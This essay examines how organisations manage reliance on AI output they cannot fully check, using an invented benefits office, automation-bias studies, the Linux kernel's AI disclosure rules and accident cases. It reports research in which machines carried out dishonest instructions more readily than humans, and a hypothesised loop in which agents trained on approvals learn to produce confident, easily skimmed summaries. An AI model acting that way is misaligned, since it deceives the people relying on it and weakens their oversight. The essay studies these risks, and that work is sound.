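# How organisations control their reliance on AI work they cannot fully check

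## Relying on AI work that cannot all be checked

Organisations have always relied on some work that nobody in charge checked line by line. A director signs accounts that a clerk prepared, and an airline trusts its mechanics' log entries. Generative AI, software that produces text, code and analysis on request, makes this trust harder to manage because it can draft letters, programs, research summaries and decisions on individual cases faster than qualified staff can read them. The organisation that uses such a system is called the deployer, and the company that built it is the provider. The deployer has to decide which drafts a person will check before anyone acts on them.

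The share of US workers who use general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Research on supervising AI work has not kept pace. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) identifies no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output. A few other papers from 2026 model the problem, mostly without data.

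### An invented office

A hypothetical office decides claims for a public payment. Each day an AI system drafts 1,000 decisions for it, and 20 of them (2%) are wrong. The office has ten reviewers, who each work eight hours a day. Reading a draft carefully takes twelve minutes, so each reviewer can check 40 a day.

The office can therefore examine 400 decisions properly, and 600 go out unread. If the reviewers pick their 400 at random, they will see about 8 of the day's 20 errors, and the other 12 will reach claimants however good the reviewers are. The office could instead have a person read every draft, but each reviewer would then have to handle 100 a day, with a little under five minutes for each. If careful reviewers would catch every error in the 400 decisions they read, reading everything is better only if the hurried reviewers still notice more than 40% of the errors.

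A more accurate AI system would not necessarily solve the office's problem. Suppose the next version halves the error rate to 1% and the office, encouraged, triples its daily intake to 3,000. It would then have 30 wrong drafts a day, and its reviewers could read only about one draft in eight.

### Over-reliance, automation bias and complacency

Sending out 600 decisions unread can be reasonable. An organisation over-relies on AI when it acts on an output with less checking than is warranted by the chance of an error and the harm it would do. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer reads an average of 50 drafts for every wrong one, which takes ten hours. Leaving the drafts unread is sensible if a wrong decision does less damage than those ten hours are worth, but the office is over-relying on the AI if a wrong decision leaves a family unable to pay its rent.

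Researchers often use a narrower test. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. This works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows which advice is wrong, but people in an office find out later or never. Under this test, a reviewer who approves drafts unread has not over-relied if the drafts happen to be correct. The same paper warns against treating agreement with an accurate system as a sign of good judgement, since the user may simply be complying. A clerk in the invented office who approved all 1,000 drafts without opening one would be right 98% of the time.

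Over-reliance is a behaviour, so people can over-rely on a system they don't trust. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from trust because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. For example, a reviewer with 100 drafts to check may doubt the AI and approve its work anyway.

Two older terms, automation bias and complacency, describe the reviewer's state of mind more closely. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other available information contradicts it, as when a reviewer finds a payslip in the claimant's file that contradicts the draft but approves the draft anyway. Complacency is leaving the output unchecked because one assumes it is right, as when a reviewer never opens the file. Bengio and colleagues explain that automation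 bias leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found both tendencies in experts as well as novices. Complacency occurred when several tasks competed for a person's attention, and simple practice did not overcome it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

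Most of that evidence predates present AI systems. In *Bias in the Loop*, one of the newer experiments that Bengio and colleagues cite, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online participants to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, including some wrong ones, and presented them as the work of an AI. Participants rejected fewer figures if they had to type in the right value each time, and people with a favourable view of AI let more errors through. But the extra typing did not reduce overall accuracy, because it also discouraged people from "correcting" figures that were right. Accuracy was 68% with the typing and 66% without, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

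*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. When the AI rating was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

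How far such findings apply to ordinary work is uncertain. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while five of the nine that found it recruited online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The radiologists' results show that professional experience does not always prevent automation bias, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that percentages measured in a laboratory will hold in an office.

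*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one. The pathologists had already been wrong without help in 81 of the 93, and in the other 12 they had been right and switched to the AI's wrong answer. Across the whole trial, 477 readings went from wrong to right with AI assistance and 32 lost accuracy. Agreement with a mistaken AI is therefore poor evidence that the AI misled the checker, because sometimes the checker could not have caught the error anyway.

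### Why checking falls short

Checking capacity is the amount of work an organisation's qualified people can examine properly in a given time. In the invented office, it is 400 decisions a day. Real organisations run short of it because there is too much output, their people know too little about the work, or nobody has an independent way to establish the right answer. Hiring helps with the first problem but may not help with the other two.

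In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) compare the rate at which decisions arrive for approval with the rate at which a person can verify them. For the office, that ratio is 1,000 to 400, or 2.5. They argue that past some threshold, verification collapses and reviewers rely on quick-to-read signals, such as a green tick from an automated test, to approve work. They do not measure where the threshold lies. If they are right and the office is past it, hurried readers will fall well below the 40% they need, and the office should have its reviewers read 400 drafts carefully.

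In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), the share of work that is checked shrinks as volume grows. Suppose software can do 20% of the checking and staff have time for half of the rest. The organisation then checks 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, of its output. The formula does not estimate how many errors the unchecked 40% contains. Economic pressure drives the growth in volume. In the model of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the cost of producing work by machine falls faster than the cost of verifying it, so organisations have a constant incentive to use the work unverified.

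**Too little expertise.** An AI agent may act faster than a person can review, or it may work outside the reviewer's field. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists these as separate obstacles to supervision. Beck and colleagues' experiment shows how much a lack of expertise can matter. Participants caught 82% of the errors that amounted to a misspelt number, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for a valid emissions figure, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Adding reviewers with the same knowledge would provide more reviewing time without adding much of that understanding.

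In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) measure capacity by whether people can detect a specified error without their usual automated checker, and give little weight to whether reviewers appear on a process diagram. The European Union's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people, but it does not specify how those people should stay competent. Counting reviewers can also hide a growing workload elsewhere in the process. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a large AI conference, rose by 59.8% and its list of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach decisions, grew by only 31.9%, so each had more papers to handle on average.

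Experts can also lose skill when they rely on AI. After clinics introduced AI-assisted detection in colonoscopy, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. That is a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, though Bengio and colleagues describe it as 6%. The study was observational, and Gan and Gan caution that changes in effort or in the mix of patients might explain some of the fall.

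Even a reviewer with plenty of time cannot check AI work without an independent way to establish the right answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. Depending on the group, the researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned whether to trust their assistant. They followed the one that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without those answers, the five conversations taught participants little about whether to trust their assistant, and they followed the one that was always right 38% of the time and the one that was always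 wrong 48%.

Those questions had known answers, but for much office work, organisations learn whether it was right only later, as with a forecast, or never, as when a claimant accepts a wrong refusal and does not appeal. Ibrahim and colleagues write that over-reliance is hard to detect in creative and ethical judgements because no clear benchmark exists for them.

### What each control does, and when

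Suppose the AI in the invented office misreads a payslip and drafts a refusal for a woman who qualifies. Review, the examination of a piece of work before anyone uses it, is the first chance to stop the error. The reviewer needs time, knowledge of the rules and the payslip itself, and he needs to write down what he looked at. If he gives a silent approval, meaning one without a comment, the record will look the same whether he studied the file or glanced at a tick, as Romanchuk and Bondar observe of software approvals. Even if he records his checks diligently, recorded acceptance does not by itself establish that the work is correct, as *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes of safety-critical design.

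An audit may find the refusal after it has gone out. In an audit, someone other than the reviewer examines a sample of finished decisions or checks whether the reviews took place. The auditor needs a complete list of decisions to draw the sample from and the original documents to check those decisions against. An audit can also show reviewers where they went wrong, feedback that some of Jones and colleagues' participants lacked. Bengio and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, for formal reviews of AI models and of an organisation's compliance with standards.

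Somebody must then trace the error. For this the office needs an audit trail, which is a time-ordered, protected record of what each system produced, from what inputs, and who approved it. Staff have to keep the trail from the start, because it is hard to work out months later which version of the software read the payslip. A good trail gives the office traceability, the ability to follow an output back to its sources and forward to everything that used it. Here, staff could trace the refusal back to the misread payslip and check whether it has already stopped some other payment to the same household.

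The last control, rollback, returns a system, record or decision to an earlier state. Here, the office withdraws the refusal and reopens the claim. Rollback depends on an audit or a complaint to reveal the error, and on the trail to show what the earlier state was and which other records to restore. It cannot undo the month the woman went without money. For that, the office can only take a compensating action, a new step that offsets an effect it cannot reverse, such as paying the arrears with interest. The office therefore depends more on proper review beforehand when a decision is harder to undo.

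### Whose failure it is

Suppose a reviewer approves a wrong refusal even though the relevant payslip is in the file, but his office gave him 100 drafts to read in a day when he could read only 40. Three accounts differ on whether the reviewer failed or the office made the failure likely. The answer bears on who is accountable, meaning who is expected to justify their conduct and to bear consequences if the justification fails.

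Under the duty account, the reviewer failed, because anyone who approves a decision should examine it properly first and withhold approval otherwise. Under the organisational account, the office failed, because it set the workload, staffing and targets under which most reviewers would eventually let such an error through. Under the control account, each party is responsible for what it could change: the reviewer for how he used the time he had, the office for how much he had to read, and the provider for faults in the system it built.

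## The view that over-reliance is a failure of personal duty

When a reviewer in the invented office approves a refusal, he vouches for it. The claimant cannot see how the AI read her payslip, so she has to take his approval as a sign that somebody looked at her file. He knows the AI makes mistakes, and he chooses whether to open the file.

Unlike workload alone, the duty account explains why people with the same task and tools check differently. Everyone in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment had access to the company tables, yet participants with a favourable view of AI let more errors through. The duty account also matches a common understanding of what a signature is for, which courts apply when they sanction lawyers for citing cases an AI invented.

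### Clifford's shipowner

The best-known version of the argument is in Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), which describes a shipowner about to send a ship of emigrants to sea. He knows that the ship is old, was poorly built and has often needed repairs. He wonders whether he ought to have it overhauled, which would be expensive, but talks himself out of his doubts. He tells himself that the ship has come home safely many times, that Providence will protect the passengers, and that he should not distrust the builders and contractors. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

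Clifford, an English mathematician, holds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner sincerely believed that the ship was sound, but "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". He had reached his belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford would blame him just as much if the ship had arrived safely. The owner would then be "not found out" rather than innocent, because he had already done wrong when he let the ship sail.

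The clerk who approves all 1,000 of the office's drafts without opening one has over-relied 20 times by the laboratory test, which counts only the wrong drafts he accepted, but Clifford would find him at fault for all 1,000. An organisation that agreed with Clifford would discipline people for claiming to have checked work they had not read, whether or not anyone complained. If it waited for complaints, it would mostly punish the careless people who were unlucky.

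The clerk can reassure himself much as the owner did, by thinking that the last hundred drafts were fine and that the provider must have tested its system. The first reason may be better than the owner's, because an ageing hull's past voyages are weak evidence that it will survive the next one. If the office has recently checked a random sample of similar drafts and found 2% of them wrong, the clerk has good evidence that the next draft is probably right, but this does not justify signing a statement that he examined it. Clifford's argument is therefore a clearer objection to falsely claiming to have checked work than to leaving it unchecked.

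The argument also does not require people to check everything themselves. The owner could have paid for an overhaul, and a manager can rely on a competent reviewer's findings.

When The Spectator discussed the essay in January 1877, it thought Clifford hardly justified in using such a man to illustrate the wickedness of credulity. One reason to share that doubt is that the owner is more than credulous, since he has a warning about this particular ship and profits from ignoring it. Many people who over-rely on AI have no warning about the draft in front of them, and some of them do look. The radiologists who were misled by a wrong AI rating had the mammograms in front of them, so telling them they had a duty to look would not have helped much. The duty account fits complacency better than automation bias, because a complacent reviewer has skipped checks he could have made.

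### Dishonesty through a machine

Clifford's shipowner deceived himself to save money. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied whether people cheat more for money when a machine does it for them. Participants watched a die roll and could earn more if a higher number was reported. Some delegated the report to a machine. Depending on the condition, they wrote explicit rules for what to report, chose honest or biased data to train the machine on, or set a general goal that favoured honesty or profit. In other experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for large language models or human agents.

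Participants sought more cheating when they could choose the machine's training data or goal instead of telling it what to do. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that this held whether participants chose to delegate or had to. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

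When people gave instructions in ordinary language, they did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to. But the machines were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding prohibitions specific to the task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

The experiments tested dishonesty, whereas most over-reliance is probably carelessness. Participants knew what the die showed and stood to gain from a false report, but a reviewer who approves a draft without reading it doesn't know whether it is wrong and saves the same twelve minutes either way. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often people skip checks or how many errors they miss.

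These results lend some support to Clifford's idea that people protect themselves from knowing what they are doing. Participants were more willing to set a goal that would produce a false number than to dictate the number themselves. A reviewer may take similar comfort in leaving a file unopened, since he cannot then find a payslip that would oblige him to redo the draft. But the results also count against explaining misconduct by character alone. The way participants gave instructions changed how much cheating they asked for, even when they had no choice about delegating, so the difference cannot come only from dishonest people choosing to delegate. An organisation worried about this could require explicit instructions, whatever it thinks of its staff's morals.

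### The rules this view produces

If over-reliance is a breach of duty, an organisation needs to state the duty explicitly and assign it to someone. It can make one named person responsible for each piece of work and have that person attest that they checked it. It can also require staff to disclose their use of AI, teach them about its faults and discipline those who attest falsely.

Medical journals have adopted several of these rules. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026, with separate parts for authors, reviewers and editors. According to *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations*, a summary by the publishing-services company Enago, the section says an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The medical journal BCMJ's policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Assisted Technology*,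 requires authors to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the manuscript. It holds humans responsible for the material and advises them to review and edit AI output, which can sound authoritative but be wrong.

Some publishers give authors a statement to print, in which the authors declare that they reviewed and edited the AI's output "as needed" and take full responsibility for the publication. That wording leaves each author to decide how much checking was needed, so an author who only skimmed the text could make this declaration in good faith.

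The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has similar rules for code. As of November 2026, the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution under the project's legal terms. Only a human may add it, and that person must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. In a companion document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, the project expects contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. Maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, may reject work that a contributor cannot defend without reviewing it in detail.

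The project had good reason to want disclosure but was less successful with it. In 2025, the kernel developer Sasha Levin drew heavy criticism for submitting a patch written entirely by AI without saying so. The code worked but slowed the kernel, and it had passed both review and testing. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, admitted that nobody had reviewed it properly, partly because it had no AI label, as Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code, says yes to Copilot* reports.

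By early 2026 the kernel's documentation asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag that named the AI tool and its version. In July the project shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner (2026), the developer who proposed the change, argued that the names gave software companies free advertising and provided little useful information. On 8 October, the project's senior developers agreed to drop the tag, and the next day Levin himself posted the patch removing it from the documentation.

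The main reason was that few people used the tag. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), citing a report by the Linux news site LWN, says that 1,884 of 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle carried it, or about 10%. One maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors now use AI. If 90% of changes also involved AI, then so would about eight in nine of the untagged ones, and a maintainer could learn almost nothing from a missing tag about whether AI was used.

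Some contributors had kept quiet for fear of a backlash. Others did not know the rule existed, and Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, wrote on the project's mailing list that ignorance was one of the biggest reasons for non-compliance. Training could fix ignorance of the rule but not concealment, because a contributor can deny having used AI and, according to another message on the list, nobody has definite proof. Training is also better at teaching people a rule than at making them notice errors, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that it did not prevent automation bias.

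Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, wanted to keep some form of required disclosure. He argued that a policy has value because it makes the project's expectations clear, even if some people ignore it or cheat. Torvalds replied that he expects people to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and participants at the October meeting suggested explaining this in the cover letter. Pinchart (2026) had pointed out in July that the companion guidelines call for disclosure even without the tag. Under those guidelines, contributors should name the tools, provide the prompts, identify the parts of the patch that the tools affected and describe the testing.

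Maintainers can test understanding more easily than disclosure. They can ask a contributor why his patch takes a lock in one place and releases it in another, and a contributor who has not read his own code will struggle to answer. But asking takes maintainers' time, which is already scarce. Torvalds therefore advised them to give low priority to patches from people who know neither the kernel nor how to use the tools.

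### Someone who cannot check

A reviewer with 100 drafts to approve and time to read only 40 is the hardest case for the duty account. Nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do, so he can't have a duty to examine all 100 properly. Nor can a reviewer who has enough time but does not know the rules well enough to tell a right decision from a wrong one.

A defender of the account can reply that these reviewers have a different duty, which they can fulfil. A person who cannot check a piece of work should decline to vouch for it, or pass it on and say that it is unchecked. The reviewer could examine 40 drafts and hand back the other 60 unsigned. Clifford considers a similar excuse from a busy man who has no time for the long study that would make him a competent judge of certain questions, and answers that the man should then have no time to believe.

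Under the kernel's guidelines, contributors should not submit a change they cannot defend. Its policy on coding assistants requires an explicit statement when the assistant could not build or test a fix, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. If someone passes on unchecked work without such a statement, the next person either has to check it or wrongly assumes that it has already been checked.

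People can also limit what they vouch for. Few co-authors of a scientific paper could check every part of it. Some publishers ask each co-author to ensure that any question about the paper's accuracy is investigated and resolved, a duty that a statistician can accept without being able to repeat the chemistry. In the office, a reviewer with ten minutes left could sign a statement that he had compared the income figures with the payslips and checked nothing else.

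All this assumes that the reviewer knows what he has failed to check. A reviewer who lacks time usually knows, but one who lacks expertise may not, like the participants in Jones and colleagues' study who never saw the correct answers. A reviewer in their position could sincerely vouch for work he cannot judge, without suppressing any doubts.

He also has to be free to decline. A volunteer loses little by keeping a doubtful patch to himself, but an employee may have a screen with only two buttons, "approve" and "reject", and he can't honestly press either for a draft he has not read. If the draft is correct, rejecting it could hurt the claimant. In practice, he needs a third option that records the draft as unexamined, a manager with the authority to decide what happens to it, and some assurance that using the option will not count against him.

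Clifford would not accept the prospect of loss alone as an excuse, since his shipowner also faced great expense. But the owner would have been paying to protect passengers from a risk that he had created and profited from. A reviewer earns nothing extra from a hasty approval, and he may lose his job if he returns 60 drafts a day. It seems too harsh to blame him as much as the owner if he gives in. He can still do something less risky, such as telling his manager in writing that he has time to read only 40. If he doesn't do even that, the duty account's criticism of him is fair.

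Claimants also wait longer when reviewers return drafts they could not read. If all ten reviewers did this, 600 drafts would pile up every day. After a five-day week the office would have 3,000 of them, which would take seven and a half days to read, and about 2,940 would be correct decisions. Somebody would have to hire more reviewers, take in fewer claims, or send some decisions out unread and say so.

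The head of the office can make that choice, but the reviewers cannot. The shipowner in Clifford's example had the authority to hold the ship in port and the money to have it repaired. A reviewer's position is closer to that of a ship's carpenter who has to certify 100 hulls by evening. Once the reviewers have reported that they cannot read most of the drafts, the head of the office has doubts about the work and the means to settle them. If he keeps sending out decisions under the reviewers' names, Clifford's argument applies more strongly to him than to any reviewer.

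## The view that over-reliance comes from how work is organised

Suppose two offices handle the same kind of claim with the same AI system, but one gives each reviewer 40 drafts a day and the other gives each reviewer 100. They then exchange reviewers for a month. If over-reliance comes from how work is organised, the busier office should still miss more errors, because the careful reviewers who join it now have under five minutes for each draft and will start to miss the same errors as their predecessors. If it is a personal failing, the reviewers who missed more errors before the exchange should keep doing so in the less busy office.

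The main claim is that ordinary, conscientious people will accept much the same errors if they have the same workload, targets and tools. If so, dismissing a reviewer who approved the mistaken refusal of a claim does little for the next claimant, because the replacement will work under the same conditions.

### Two ways to explain an error

The psychologist James Reason (2000) gives the best-known version of this contrast in *Human error*, an article for doctors. He distinguishes a person approach to mistakes from a system approach. The person approach attributes mistakes to forgetfulness, inattention or moral weakness in people on the front line, such as nurses and surgeons. The system approach focuses on the conditions those people work under, and on building defences that prevent errors or limit their harm.

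Reason assumes that even the best organisations should expect errors. *It is time to talk about people*, a paper on healthcare, explains his "Swiss cheese" model, in which each defence has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. In the invented office, the AI misreads a payslip, an automated test checks only that the letter has the right format, and a reviewer with five minutes to check the letter approves it. Reason would call the approval an active failure, and the workload and the shallow test latent failures, which existed before the review began.

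Reason objects that the person approach separates an unsafe act from its context. An office that reprimands each reviewer who overlooks a payslip may never notice that its software hides payslips behind a second tab. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*, which summarises his argument, adds that people find it easier and more satisfying to blame an individual than an institution. Reason's contrast helps investigators decide where to look, but it does not measure what share of errors they will find there.

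### What wears checking down

Output targets are the most direct pressure. A reviewer who clears 100 drafts a day looks two and a half times as productive as a colleague who clears 40. A missed error does not appear in that day's figures. It turns up weeks later as an appeal, often in another team's statistics, or never. Managers who promote people on these figures will promote the faster reviewer, and newcomers will copy him, even if nobody has decided that checking is unimportant.

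Reviewers can also lose concentration when they have no target to meet. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft, cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Bainbridge notes that requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Office work differs in that a reviewer gets a new draft every few minutes. But if 2% of drafts are wrong, someone who reads 40 a day meets a wrong one less than once a day on average, and could easily tick a box marked "payslip compared" just as inattentively.

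Skills fade when people stop using them. Bainbridge notes that people recall knowledge well only if they use it often, and that they gain this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once operated them manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. The office may be in the same position. Its older reviewers once decided claims by hand and can tell when a refusal looks odd, but its newer ones have only approved drafts.

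Her most serious irony is that an organisation installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more information than a person can, the person cannot tell which of its decisions to accept. This problem applies less to the invented office, where a reviewer can still compare one income figure with one payslip, than to an organisation whose AI summarises ten thousand pages that nobody has read.

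Responsibility also gets lost when many people share it. The provider may assume that the deployer tests the system on its own claims, the deployer may assume that the provider has already tested it, and the reviewer may assume that somebody tested it before he got it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, borrows the phrase "the problem of many hands" from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum for cases where the number of people involved hides what each of them did.

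An organisation that fixes these problems alone can lose business to competitors. Suppose two firms bid to process the office's 1,000 claims a day. A firm that examines every draft for twelve minutes needs 25 reviewers, and one that examines only 400 needs ten. The buyer sees the difference in price but may never see the dozen wrong decisions that the cheaper firm sends out unread. The careful firm will tend to lose the contract unless the buyer asks both firms for evidence about errors.

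More pressure does not always make people defer more to a computer. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation by Sinaiko that operators with light loads let the computer do most of the task assignment, while those with heavy loads overrode it much more often. Overriding it may have seemed quicker. In the invented office, overriding is slower because a reviewer who rejects a draft has to write a new one. The effect of a heavy load therefore depends partly on which choice the organisation has made easier.

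### The person nearest the accident

When something goes wrong, the organisation's part in it is harder to see than the reviewer's signature. Elish, an anthropologist, calls a reviewer in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The reviewer takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation.

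One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency cooling pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The clogged pipe at the start of the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

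In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. The two pilots at the controls could not feel each other's inputs, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots.

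Elish objects that accounts of such accidents tend to stop at the operator, though she says that the operators' actions worsened the Three Mile Island accident. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, a preliminary federal report found that the software had failed to recognise her and that the car's built-in automatic braking had been off. The safety driver had been looking down. A year later, according to MIT Technology Review, Uber was clear of criminal liability but the driver could still face a manslaughter charge.

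Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits went against its manufacturer. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had already found the fault, and the technicians could not have known the machine was malfunctioning. A reviewer who approves a wrong refusal is more exposed to blame than those technicians, because the payslip was in the file and his name is on the decision. Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they don't show how often it occurs.

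### Rules that require a human

Many governments respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policy documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, which an agency can get round by adding a person who approves everything. Others stress that officials may override the algorithm. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

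Green argues that most of the evidence is against all three. People often override algorithms at the wrong moments. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. In some studies, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, although policymakers hope that explanations will help people spot mistakes.

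Green's second criticism is that these rules legitimise systems that people cannot oversee. Detroit police arrested a man after a false facial recognition match, and their chief blamed sloppy investigative work, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, requiring a human check lets leaders and vendors take credit for an algorithm when it works and blame its operators when it doesn't. He would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before adopting it.

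Much of this evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will offend again, which nobody can verify when they are made. A reviewer who compares a draft with a payslip has an easier task, so Green's argument is stronger against oversight of forecasts than against checks on documents. He also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania, which found that staff did override many of the tool's errors. Where Green's argument holds, it also weakens the case for giving reviewers more time, a remedy the organisational account favours. If people cannot judge a system's output however long they look at it, the organisation should improve the system or stop using it.

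### How overseeing AI weakens the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and ask users for approval along the way. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, actions and text faster than users can follow. Users approve one request after another and gradually stop paying attention. Because they no longer do the work themselves, they also lose the knowledge they would need to notice a mistake. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

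Training could make this worse. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired user's quick click counts as a success, just as a careful approval does. Without anyone intending it, the agent may then learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, because these get approved, and users will examine them even less. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility but do not demonstrate it in a working product.

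Their evidence for the wider claim is uneven. They draw on decades of research into automation, but some of their testimony about the tedium of supervising agents comes from a blog post and an anonymous Reddit user. A study they cite on reduced brain connectivity involved people writing essays with AI, not reviewing its work. Supervision seems likely to dull attention over a long session, but it is less certain to do lasting damage to judgement.

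They ask developers to add some friction. An agent could ask users to record their own view before showing its recommendation, or require explicit verification before a consequential step. It could also group related actions so that users can judge them together, and leave checks that need no judgement to software. Some of these measures would add a lot of work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer. If reviewers in the office had to decide every claim before they saw the draft, the AI would save them little time.

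Mitchell and colleagues propose that deployers enforce breaks, rotate staff between tasks, share long jobs among several people and have everyone regularly work without AI. Deployers would also drop targets that reward volume, bar people from giving approvals that benefit them, and look for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use it to evaluate performance.

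Organisations could also plant known errors in the AI's output. If a reviewer misses one, the organisation gives him a break, another task or more training, whereas on the duty account it might discipline him. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. Losing some trust is less of a worry where reviewers trust the system too much. The organisation would still have to remove the planted drafts before they reach claimants. It would also have to count how many correct drafts reviewers reject, because reviewers who expect planted errors may start to reject good work.

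Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that users judge the results of a search engine but have to authorise the actions of an agent, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are reasons adaptation may be harder, but only studies that follow the same users for years could show whether it fails.

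Others expect better tools, including clearer explanations and fuller logs, to solve the problem, and Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. But people need attention to use an explanation, and they are short of it by the end of a long shift, which no interface can shorten.

The last view is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Those who attribute over-reliance to how work is organised answer that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that developers who train AI on human ratings rely on the same tired people. Their reply does not rule out a narrower version of the view. If a system's error rate on routine letters became low enough, leaving most of them unread would not be over-reliance.

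### What the organisation would change

An office that accepted the organisational account would start by limiting the AI's output to the 400 drafts a day that its reviewers can examine. Such a limit suits reports or software features that an organisation could do without. But claims arrive whether or not an AI drafts the decisions, so in the invented office the limit would create the same backlog as returning drafts unread.

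The head of the office would also stop ranking reviewers by the number of drafts they clear, and would protect their reading time. Otherwise reviewers will use any time they save on easy drafts to clear more drafts instead of spending it on difficult ones.

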